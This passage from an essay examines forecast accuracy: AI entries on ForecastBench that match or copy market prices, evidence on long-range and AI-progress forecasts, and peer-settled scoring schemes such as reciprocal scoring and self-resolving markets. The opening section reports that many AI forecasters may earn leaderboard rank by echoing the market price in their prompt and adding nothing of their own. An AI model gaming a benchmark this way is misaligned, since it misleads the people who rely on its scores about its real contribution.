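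Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what score a forecaster would get by copying. The scale is the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after an adjustment for difficulty. Higher is better, and always answering 50 percent earns about 50. The results for market questions in August 2026 were:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
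| The same baseline models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Median of superforecasters, from 2024 | 75.6 |
| Best named AI system, by Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The baseline models gained about 16 points from seeing the market price, but would have gained more by submitting it unchanged. Of the 527 entries that had answered enough questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. This comparison is slightly unfair to the entries because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than a forecaster that copied the price in the prompt.

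The strongest systems do seem to add something to the market price. Cassi's lead over the market is statistically significant when tested alone, and Dominus argues that testing it alone is fair because others had singled Cassi out beforehand. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no detectable difference in accuracy between superforecasters and either Cassi's system or the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The superforecasters had also seen the market price, and their forecasts were two years old by then.

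It is harder to tell how much of a good score comes from independent work. In one anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard, 67 percent of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. Dominus warns that this doesn't prove copying, since a system could reach the same numbers through its own research. *Beyond Brier* makes the same point about the score, which can't distinguish a forecaster who reads the price from one who reaches it by reasoning.

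Metaculus runs its own comparison, FutureEval. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review of 11 analyses, reports that by May the best general-purpose models were close to the community prediction but still behind Metaculus's professional forecasters. Systems built for forecasting do better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that one of them came third in that spring's Metaculus Cup, behind two humans.

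Metaculus researchers also tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts closer to the community prediction. The forecasts did move closer, but on about 350 live questions the tuned prompt averaged 2.76 points, compared with 4.71 for the original. The review lists several possible reasons, including out-of-date community predictions in the training data, so the result doesn't prove that imitation always lowers scores.

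### What an AI adds to the average

An AI can be less accurate than the crowd and still improve the crowd's forecast. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did worse than the market consensus on heavily traded questions, but a combination of its forecasts and the consensus did better than the consensus alone. Suppose the market's errors have a variance of 1 and the AI's have a variance of 2. If the errors are independent, the error of a simple average has a variance of (1 + 2)/4, or 0.75. If the AI had copied the market, it would have looked more accurate on its own, but the variance of the average would have stayed at 1.

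A leaderboard is a poor guide to which AI a forecasting site should add to its aggregate, because copying other forecasters raises a system's rank while leaving it with nothing new to add. Adding many systems doesn't solve this if they all copy, or if they run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

Metaculus leaves bots out of the community prediction by default. Excluding the influence of language models is harder, because its human forecasters, including the professionals, use them. A person who asks a chatbot about AGI may get an answer based on a Metaculus median it found online. If she submits that answer, Metaculus will count it as a new human forecast.

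## How accurate are forecasts made years ahead, about AI and in general?

Copying and early selling would matter less if long-range forecasts turned out to be accurate anyway. Their accuracy is hard to check because people ask different kinds of questions about next week than about the next decade.

A fair test of whether forecasts get less accurate further ahead follows the same question over time, because some questions are harder than others. In an invented example, forecasters give the home team a 50 percent chance of winning a match a week before it and 60 percent the day before. The team wins, so they earn Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.16. They also forecast whether a certain country will leave the United Nations within five years, giving it a 10 percent chance at the start and 2 percent with a year to go. The country stays, so they earn 0.01 and 0.0004. The later forecast was better on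 each question. But if someone pools all four, the forecasts made a year or more ahead look far more accurate than those made within a week, because the match was harder to predict at any distance.

### The same question, early and late

*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the blogger niplav, analyzes about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, an older site where hobbyists record their predictions. The forecasts looked between one day and ten years ahead. When each site's forecasts were pooled, the correlation between horizon and Brier score was close to zero, at 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. PredictionBook questions that took longer to resolve received slightly better forecasts. Within a single question, however, forecasts on both sites generally improved as the resolution approached.

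niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead people can forecast before they do no better than chance. The answer ranged from less than a day to about 10²¹ years, depending on the site, the comparison and the curve. The data evidently can't settle it.

Charles Dillon found, in data from the same two sites, that events happened less often than people expected and that the gap tended to widen with the horizon. He fitted a correction to the PredictionBook forecasts that lowered a 70 percent forecast to 64 percent if the question had less than a year to run, and to 49 percent if it had more than five years. These figures are rough, since only 1,369 of the 47,548 forecasts looked more than five years ahead. One plausible reason for the bias is that most questions ask whether something will happen, and people don't like to put a low probability on a plausible event that still has years to occur.

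Manifold seems to have the same bias. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* reports that prices were about 8 percentage points too high on average three days after a market opened, and 1 point too high three days before the end. Across 4,215 markets on AI, early prices had 17 percent less squared error than a forecaster who always states the overall share of AI markets that resolve Yes. The improvement was 31 percent halfway through and 64 percent near the end. But a commenter pointed out that the author had selected markets using facts nobody knew at the time, such as how long each would last, and the author decided to withdraw the post. The direction of these results is believable, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

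### Prices a few months ahead

The classic evidence that markets forecast well far in advance comes from US presidential elections. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared 964 national polls from 1988 to 2004 with Iowa Electronic Markets prices for contracts on how the two main parties would split the vote. The market was closer to the final result 74 percent of the time. It did significantly better than the polls in all five elections when forecasting more than 100 days ahead.

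Polls are a weak benchmark, since a poll in June measures how people would vote if the election were held then. The comparison also shows that researchers used to call a few months the long run.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, asked whether prices mean what they appear to mean, using 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. He measured calibration by fitting the equation

ln(actual odds) = *a* + *b* × ln(odds implied by the price),

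where the odds are the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. The number *b* is the calibration slope. If it equals 1, and *a* is zero, prices match how often events happen. If it is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, and if it is below 1, they are too extreme.

Averaged across subjects, the slope on Kalshi rose from 0.99 in the last hour before resolution to 1.32 when more than a month remained. A contract priced at 70 cents has implied odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. Raising those odds to the power 1.32 gives 3.06, which is a probability of about 75 percent. The same correction turns a price of 10 cents into a probability of about 5 percent.

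The average hides large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Last hour | 1–2 days | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Le concludes that all markets are underconfident about the distant future, although his own table shows an exception for entertainment. Page and Clemen had similarly found that prices on Intrade were too close to 50 cents, and this would be partly explained by traders' money being locked up until a question resolves. But that can't explain why political markets are still underconfident a day or two before resolution (a slope of 1.52), when waiting costs a trader almost nothing. Le suggests that large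 bets by confident partisans on opposite sides cancel out and keep the price near 50 cents.

For the 2035 contract at 40 cents, the correction is small. A slope of 1.32 lowers the probability to 37 percent, and the political slope of 1.73 lowers it to 33 percent. But nobody knows which slope to use, because Le's longest time category starts at one month and he has no separate category for AI. A well-calibrated market can also be uninformative. If exactly 30 percent of contracts resolve Yes, a market that prices every contract at 30 cents is perfectly calibrated, but its prices don't help traders distinguish the contracts that will resolve Yes from the rest.

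### Whether and when

The answer to a question such as "Will there be AGI by 2030?" depends on whether AGI will happen at all and, if so, when. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) presents a way to separate the two using deadline ladders.

One of their examples is the US strike on Iran on February 28, 2026. A week earlier, Polymarket traders were paying 20 cents for a strike by February 28, 63 cents for one by March 31 and 75 cents for one by December 31. At those prices, the chance of a strike that year was 75 percent, and the chance that it would come within the week, if it came that year, was 0.20/0.75, or 27 percent. Someone who looked only at the February contract would have thought traders considered a strike unlikely, when they mainly thought it would come later.

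Fan and colleagues did this for every day on which they had enough prices, in 282 ladders about geopolitical conflicts. They scored each ladder with the logarithmic rule, under which the score splits exactly into a part for whether the event happened and a part for when. For the first part, they compared the market with a forecaster who knows only how often such events happen. For the second, they compared it with a forecaster who accepts the market's overall probability but thinks the event is equally likely on each remaining day until it happens.

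Prices added 0.25 bits of information per day about whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits about when. Only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing, and the margin of error for the timing figure includes zero. Nearly all of the timing information came from days when prices put the event's chance above 50 percent. When prices put it below 20 percent, they predicted the date worse than an even spread across the possible dates.

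Fan and colleagues also dated 208 surprise events, such as military strikes and ceasefires, by the first public report. One day before that report, the main contract on the event was at 50 cents or more in only 56 percent of the cases where it was trading. For 51 scheduled central-bank decisions, the share was 100 percent. Among the surprise events, the median price a day ahead was 97 cents for talks and meetings but 32 cents for military strikes.

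The 56 percent figure is weaker evidence against the markets than it seems, because Fan and colleagues counted only events that happened. If a market correctly gives ten possible strikes a 30 percent chance each, about three will occur, and each of those will count as a miss. The split between whether and when an event happens is better evidence about prices, because it also includes ladders whose event never happened.

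This matters for AGI because many people who argue about dates agree that AGI will arrive eventually and disagree almost entirely about timing, which is where prices on conflicts held the least information. Kalshi's contracts on OpenAI announcing AGI also have successive deadlines. In April 2026, an announcement before 2027 was priced at 15 cents, before 2028 at 26 cents, and before 2030 at 44 cents. Someone who knew only the 44-cent price, and assumed the same chance every day until an announcement came, would have put the earlier two at about 11 and 23 cents. The actual prices were only about 3 or 4 cents higher, so they added little information about timing within those years.

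Traders bet heavily on dates. When Fan and colleagues split traders' gains and losses the same way, $836 million was due to timing and $662 million to whether the event would happen. A small group of large accounts seemed to have skill at timing, but following their trades predicted whether an event would occur within days no better than the current price did.

The analogy between conflicts and AI is weak in at least two ways. Governments hide a planned strike until it happens, while AI companies publish test scores that have followed fairly steady trends, so the date when a model reaches a given score may be easier to predict. An announcement of AGI is more like a strike, since a few executives can decide on it in private. The ladders also mostly covered weeks and months. Too few AI ladders have resolved to show whether traders on a question with nine years to run would know even less about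 timing than they did about Iran, or whether slowly accumulating evidence would help them.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

People have made many forecasts decades ahead, but few can be scored. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast gave no probability or range, so whether it counts as accurate is subjective.

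The best exception is a small study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024). Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. By 2022 every deadline had passed.

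The researchers compared these forecasts with a benchmark that no forecaster could have used, which was to state for every question the share of events that actually occurred by that deadline. The Brier scores were:

| Years ahead | Nuclear: benchmark | Nuclear: non-experts | Nuclear: experts | Borders: benchmark | Borders: non-experts | Borders: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
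| 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasters' scores get worse over longer horizons, but so do the benchmark's, because more happens in 25 years than in five and the outcomes become more mixed. The gap between the two is therefore more useful than the scores alone. On borders, forecasters had about a third less error than the benchmark at five years but only about an eighth less at 25. The nuclear experts still had half the benchmark's error at 25 years. On average, they had given a 72 percent chance to the countries that went nuclear and 9 percent to those that didn't.

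This is evidence that some people can forecast some things decades ahead, though Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they made the task easier by choosing subjects that change slowly and countries that were already under suspicion. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Expertise did not improve forecasts about borders.

Over 25 years, forecasters overestimated the probability of nuclear proliferation by 6 percentage points but underestimated that of border changes by 3. Dillon's bias toward expecting events therefore doesn't apply to every long-range question.

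Tetlock and colleagues checked whether people's answers for different deadlines fitted together. If the risk stays the same each year, a 20 percent chance over five years implies

1 − (1 − 0.20)⁵ = 0.67

over 25 years. Most people who began at 10 percent or higher raised their forecasts by less than this formula requires. The risk could of course fall over time. But the result is a warning about AI ladders, where a person might think hard about 2030 and then add a few points for 2035.

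The accuracy figures are weak evidence about AI forecasts. An expert on the spread of nuclear weapons can learn from history how often countries try and fail to get them, but AGI has no comparable record of earlier cases.

### The record on AI so far

The largest scored test of experts and superforecasters on AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022. Its 169 participants made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on which superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

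Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters were further off. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than participants expected on MMLU, on the mathematics benchmark MATH and on QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the experts predicted in 2022 that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

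In June 2025 the institute started a panel that answers new questions about AI every month or so, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. Its members include AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters. The writer Benjamin Todd joined that August. Fourteen months later, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened:

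| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by the research group METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
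| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median AI researcher, surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

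On the two benchmarks, Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, so the typical forecast was even further off. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment by now.

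The failures in these six rows are not independent, because the same models produced the test scores, the longer tasks and much of the revenue. Someone who misjudged how fast models would improve would have missed on most of the six.

Forecasters have done better in other evaluations. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey about benchmark results one year ahead. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60 percent and the result was 72.6. The only large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters expected 62 percent and models reached 82. The survey's median for FrontierMath in 2025 was higher than Todd's forecast for 2026, so forecasts depend heavily on who makes them.

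Forecasts can also overestimate progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described very fast progress toward superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace it described. By July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75 percent. Revenue, however, was higher than the scenario predicted. The scenario put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion.

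Earlier studies found that AI forecasts on Metaculus were better than chance but worse than the site's forecasts on other subjects, according to a review for Open Philanthropy. The review also examined a tournament with cash prizes, in which forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks.

People who forecast AI's benchmark scores have usually guessed too low. This is the opposite of the bias Dillon found, so applying his correction would have made most of these forecasts worse. One reason may be that these forecasters have to estimate how fast models will continue to improve, rather than whether some unusual event will occur.

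### How little of this is long-range

Nearly all of these results are for forecasts made three years ahead or less. The tournament's questions covered at most three years, the survey that Epoch AI scored covered one year, and the expert panel is 18 months old. The two Metaculus questions on general AI date from 2020 and were still open in mid-2026.

The main systematic record of AI forecasts beyond three years is a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers gave dates for 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that the researchers had got the pace of progress "just right". The other evidence at this range consists of scattered cases, such as the Olympiad gold medal, which experts expected to take eight years but which took three.

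The scattered cases are also a biased sample. Suppose researchers predict that AI will reach ten milestones in 2040, and it has reached two or three of them by 2026. Someone checking the forecasts in 2026 can count only those two or three, all of which make the researchers look too cautious. If AI is late on the rest, the checker will not find out until 2040 or later. The 2054 forecast for a famous mathematical problem is in the record because AI already seems to have beaten that date.

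The same thing happens on a smaller scale in Todd's table. He wrote in October 2026, when AI could already have beaten a forecast for December but could not yet have fallen short of one. This doesn't affect the tournament's benchmark questions or Epoch AI's survey, whose fixed dates had passed. The finding that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores over one to three years is therefore fairly solid. We don't yet know whether they are also too cautious about what AI will do in 2035.

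### Shared mistakes and copied ones

Forecasters who never look at each other's answers can make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence, so herding is not necessarily the cause when almost everyone is wrong in the same direction.

Todd explains his own errors in this way. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also failed to see that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test is as big as a rise from 10 to 20. If a score has doubled from 2 to 4 percent, someone who expects another two points each period will forecast 8 percent after two more periods, while someone who expects it to keep doubling will forecast 16. If it does keep doubling, forecasters who all make the first calculation will agree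 closely and all be too low, even if none of them copied the others.

Most of the data can't show whether forecasters are copying one another or relying on the same trend line, because both narrow the spread of forecasts and the final scores look the same. Participants in the 2022 tournament discussed their forecasts and, on the longest-range questions, were also rewarded for predicting one another's answers, so either explanation could apply. Changes over time are just as ambiguous. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that both groups on the expert panel raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026, but they may have been reacting to the new models or to other people's reactions to those models.

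Superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders gave different answers, which is weak evidence that they weren't all following a single crowd. Each group could still have been following its own crowd.

Tetlock's forecasters provide better evidence that people can make the same mistake without copying each other. They filled in questionnaires in 1988 and 1997, when there was no community prediction to look up, and they still collectively overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons. People forecasting AI today can share a mistake in the same way, and a published median can then seem to confirm it.

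## Can a question be settled by other people's forecasts on purpose?

Tetlock had to wait until 2022 to finish scoring forecasts he had collected in 1997, and some questions never get an answer. For example, nobody will observe how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 under a policy the government didn't adopt. Some researchers have therefore proposed peer-settled questions, in which they score or pay people by comparing their forecasts with other people's. The researchers deliberately reward predicting other forecasters, but try to design the rewards so that the best way to do this is to predict the world.

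Paying people only for giving the same answer can discourage them from using what they know. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) describes a game in which two players label the same picture and score if their labels match. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to type just "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. Similarly, an engineer with unpublished evidence about AI would do better to ignore it and enter a famous forecast. The more elaborate designs are meant to reward her for using her evidence.

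### Predicting a team of good forecasters

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that work separately. Each person's prize depends on how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to be honest, careful and unbiased, her best guess at its median is also her best guess at the truth. The other team can reason the same way about hers. Honest forecasting is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing only her own forecast.

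There are other equilibria too. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all enter zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each is an equilibrium, since anyone who gives a different number loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too, so 500 million is the only equilibrium left.

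This argument assumes that everyone who does the work expects the others to reach the same number. Careful people disagree widely about AI in 2035, so Bob could work for a week and still reach a different number from Anna.

The method also gives a forecaster little reason to use evidence that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. This may work for an article in an uncommon language, but not for a company's unpublished results, which outsiders cannot find.

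Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who expects the other team to be biased scores best by copying the bias. Karger and colleagues think this worry largely disappears when the teams have strong records, but superforecasters have underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In 2022, a forecaster who foresaw faster progress would have lost points by saying so. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) nevertheless recommends the method for long-range scenarios, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it on its longest-range questions.

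### Testing reciprocal scoring

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people, recruited online, to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In one group the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes, and in another to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, winners were chosen by lottery. The superforecasters competed for a prize based on the real outcomes.

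In the table, errors are relative to the control group's mean, and lower is better. "Full range" includes all five percentiles each person gave for a quantity, from the 5th to the 95th.

| Group | Median error, best estimate | Median error, full range | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
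| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Both scored groups did significantly better than the lottery group. The two scored groups' best estimates did not differ detectably in accuracy, but the group scored against outcomes was significantly more accurate on the full range.

This is good evidence that people will work to predict a panel they trust, but weaker evidence for the method itself, because the participants and the panel were not predicting each other. Lehmann points out that participants may have expected the superforecasters to be much closer to the truth than they were, which would have given them a stronger reason to be honest than predicting a group of equals would. The superforecasters also had a prize tied to actual outcomes, so a convenient number could not become correct just because everyone chose it. All the questions also resolved within four weeks.

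A second study did use two teams that predicted each other's forecasts, each with a dozen proven forecasters. They estimated US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, with and without 11 policies and two combinations of policies. The two teams' medians were fairly similar, and Karger and colleagues argue that their ranking of the policies holds up in hindsight. But nobody can check the estimated effects directly, and teams that rely on the same epidemiology will tend to agree whether or not it is right.

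### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, does not need a panel of experts. It asks each person for her own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Her answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share).

The average is a geometric one. Her prediction earns a separate proper score against the actual shares.

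Suppose a survey asks 100 researchers whether AI will do X by 2100. They all know that 40 of them will lean toward Yes if the evidence is strong and 10 if it is weak, and they initially consider the two cases equally likely. A researcher who leans toward Yes treats her own view as a sign that the evidence is strong. She gives that case an 80 percent chance and expects 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 Yes answers. A researcher who leans toward No gives the strong case a 40 percent chance and expects 22 Yes answers.

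If the evidence is strong and everyone is honest, 40 researchers say Yes. The average prediction was about 26, so Yes earns ln(0.40/0.26), or 0.42. No earns ln(0.60/0.73), or −0.20, although most of the researchers chose it. If the evidence is weak, Yes earns −0.83 and No earns 0.16. Before the results are in, each researcher can therefore expect:

| Her honest view | Expected score for answering Yes | Expected score for answering No |
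|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.17 | −0.12 |
| No | −0.33 | +0.02 |

Honesty is best in both rows. Someone who holds a view has one more reason than other people to think it is common, so she expects them to underestimate how many people share it.

The argument requires a large group whose members start from the same prior and are all honest. Lehmann notes that people in published forecasting datasets often have very different priors. Dishonest equilibria can also give scores at least as high as honest ones. If everyone in the example said the opposite of what they thought, and predicted the others' answers accordingly, their scores would not change. Even when the method works, it reveals what people sincerely believe, which can be wrong even if 100 researchers agree.

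Most tests have examined something simpler. Because the scoring is hard to explain, researchers usually tell participants only that honest answers will earn them the most, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". In one experiment, people asked hypothetically said they would give 77 percent of their earnings to charity, but people making the choice for real gave 44 percent. Another group, also asked hypothetically but told that honest answers would earn them the most, said 47 percent. The statement clearly helped, but it might have worked even if the researchers hadn't used truth serum scoring. Lehmann found one experiment without such a statement in which people became more honest as they saw their scores, but it tested whether they would claim to recognize made-up names, whereas forecasting requires research as well as honesty.

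There is better evidence that people can find the dishonest equilibria. In an experiment that Lehmann reviews, players repeatedly received a private signal and earned money according to how their reports compared. They quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while a control group on fixed pay was more truthful. Players in a real forecasting contest would have fewer chances to learn this. Lehmann notes that telling the truth took no effort in the experiment, which favored fixed pay.

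In the method from *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025), participants say whether they endorse a statement, then trade an asset whose value depends on how many people endorsed it. The profits of buyers and sellers indicate whose endorsements to trust, so the majority view isn't automatically accepted.

### A market that stops at random

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that uses a later forecast in place of the true outcome. People forecast one at a time, after seeing all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, there is a small chance that the market stops. The last few people are then paid a flat fee, and the final forecast determines everyone else's payment.

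Suppose the forecast was *q*′ when a forecaster arrived, she changed it to *q*, and the last forecast is *r*. She receives

*r* ln(*q*/*q*′) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*′)].

If a forecaster moves the forecast from 0.40 to 0.60 and the market ends at 0.70, she earns 0.16. If it ends at 0.50, she earns nothing. If it goes back to 0.40, she loses 0.08.

Her best choice of *q* is the value she expects *r* to have. If the others are honest, the last forecaster will have all her evidence, which he can work out from her forecast, and more. She can't predict which way the extra evidence will move his probability, so by the law of iterated expectations she expects it to equal her own on average. In the resale model of Allen, Morris and Shin, however, later buyers can't fully infer earlier traders' evidence from the price.

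A forecaster might still try to mislead the person whose forecast determines her payment. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market starts at 0.50, and the first forecaster's evidence can move her to either 0.49 or 0.99. It moves her to 0.49, and the next forecaster knows almost nothing. Suppose his forecast is the reference for a logarithmic score whose maximum is zero. This score is higher when the two agree on a forecast near certainty than when they agree on one near 0.50. She gets −0.69 if she is honest, but about −0.06 if she enters 0.99 and he believes her and enters 0.99 too.

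The remedy is to gather enough independent evidence between a forecaster's report and the later forecast used to score her that a false report would have little effect on her score. The last few people get a flat fee because too few forecasters follow them. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many later forecasters are enough to guarantee honesty. If each person has a yes-or-no clue that is right 60 percent of the time, six are enough. If some people's clues might be right 99 percent of the time, the formula requires about 670 to keep those with the 60 percent clues honest. Fewer might do in practice, but 670 informed people after each forecaster would be hard to attract to a thinly traded AI question.

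The proof assumes that everyone is rational and risk-neutral, starts from the same prior, and knows that all this is true of the others. Each person's evidence must also be useful but not overwhelming, and independent of the others' evidence once the true answer is fixed. Independence is especially doubtful for AI. If 100 forecasters have all extrapolated the same benchmark trend, the last one has hardly more evidence than the first. Srinivasan and colleagues also leave the cost of research for future work, although expensive research is a major reason for paying forecasters.

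If everyone enters the same number regardless of the evidence, nobody can gain by entering a different one. But nobody after the first person improves on the previous forecast, so they get no reward, whereas they could expect one from honest forecasting. This makes settling on a shared number unattractive but still possible. Everyone could also swap the meanings of Yes and No.

A worse equilibrium is possible if each forecaster's payment depends on a reference forecast made an even number of places later. Forecasters can then alternate between 0 and 100 percent, so that each contradicts the person before her and agrees with her reference. In theory, this pays an infinite amount. Using the same final forecast as everyone's reference avoids the problem. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiment and describe testing the design as the most important next step.

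### Paying traders the final price

A simpler method is to let people trade as usual and then pay each contract its closing price. *Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation* (Slamka, Jank and Skiera, 2012) compared ordinary payment by outcome with three payoff rules that don't depend on the outcome, like those companies use to evaluate product ideas. Markets using the three rules were almost as accurate, and prices and trading volumes were very similar until the last few hours. The late difference is consistent with traders trying to influence their own payouts, though other explanations are possible.

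Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, tried to remove this temptation by hiding the closing time. In each of ten rounds, the experimenters randomly split six people into two markets of three. Participants in both markets traded on the share of black balls in an urn and received five random draws, one a minute. One market paid according to the true share, and the other according to its own closing price. Trading stopped at a random moment one to two minutes after the last draw.

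The average squared error was 0.012 in the markets that paid the closing price and 0.033 in the ordinary ones. But one round accounts for almost all of the difference. In that round, the urn held 28 percent black balls, and the ordinary market closed at 72 percent while the other closed at 24 percent. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that ten rounds are too few to establish a difference either way.

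They explain the similarity with what they call the face-value hypothesis. The question is the one thing all the traders share, so answering it sincerely is the natural Schelling point. One participant said it wasn't clear what else anyone could do. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling people that the closing price would represent the market's judgment of the probability. Two of the six also couldn't clearly explain how payment differed between the markets.

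Ahlstrom-Vij's follow-up, *Self-resolving Information Markets*, found that the two types of market had practically the same average accuracy. Prices in markets that differed only in type also moved together more closely than prices in randomly paired markets.

These results show that paying traders the closing price doesn't automatically make them guess what other traders think instead of answering the question. But these traders had no famous forecast of the number of balls in the urn, and no company to promote by raising the price. On an AI question, a published median or a well-known executive's prediction could stand out more than the traders' own evidence. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams themselves say that the slightest sign of manipulation might stop traders from taking questions at face value.

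Replication Markets seems to be an example from outside the laboratory. Traders bet on whether published research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. The replications were late, and the organizers paid traders at the final prices.

This is weak evidence about how well such a payment rule works. The rule changed only after trading, so traders who expected the replications to decide their payout had a clear incentive to forecast the replications. A useful test would announce the rule in advance and later compare the prices with the replication results.

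The project's surveys are more informative about gaming, because the project used peer prediction to award survey prizes from the start. In one round, the staff found that about a third of the surveys came from a coordinated attack. The attack would have changed some forecasts and won some prizes, but with a smaller effect on both than the staff had feared.

### A bubble with nothing underneath

Critics can object that a contract has no fundamental value if its payout never depends on the event. If all the traders expect it to close at 80 cents, then 80 cents is the right price, regardless of what happens with AI. A trader with excellent evidence that the probability is 20 percent can't profit from it by waiting for the event to be decided, as she could in an ordinary market. A manipulator can push the price up before the close, and other traders can't count on a reward for pushing it back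 down.

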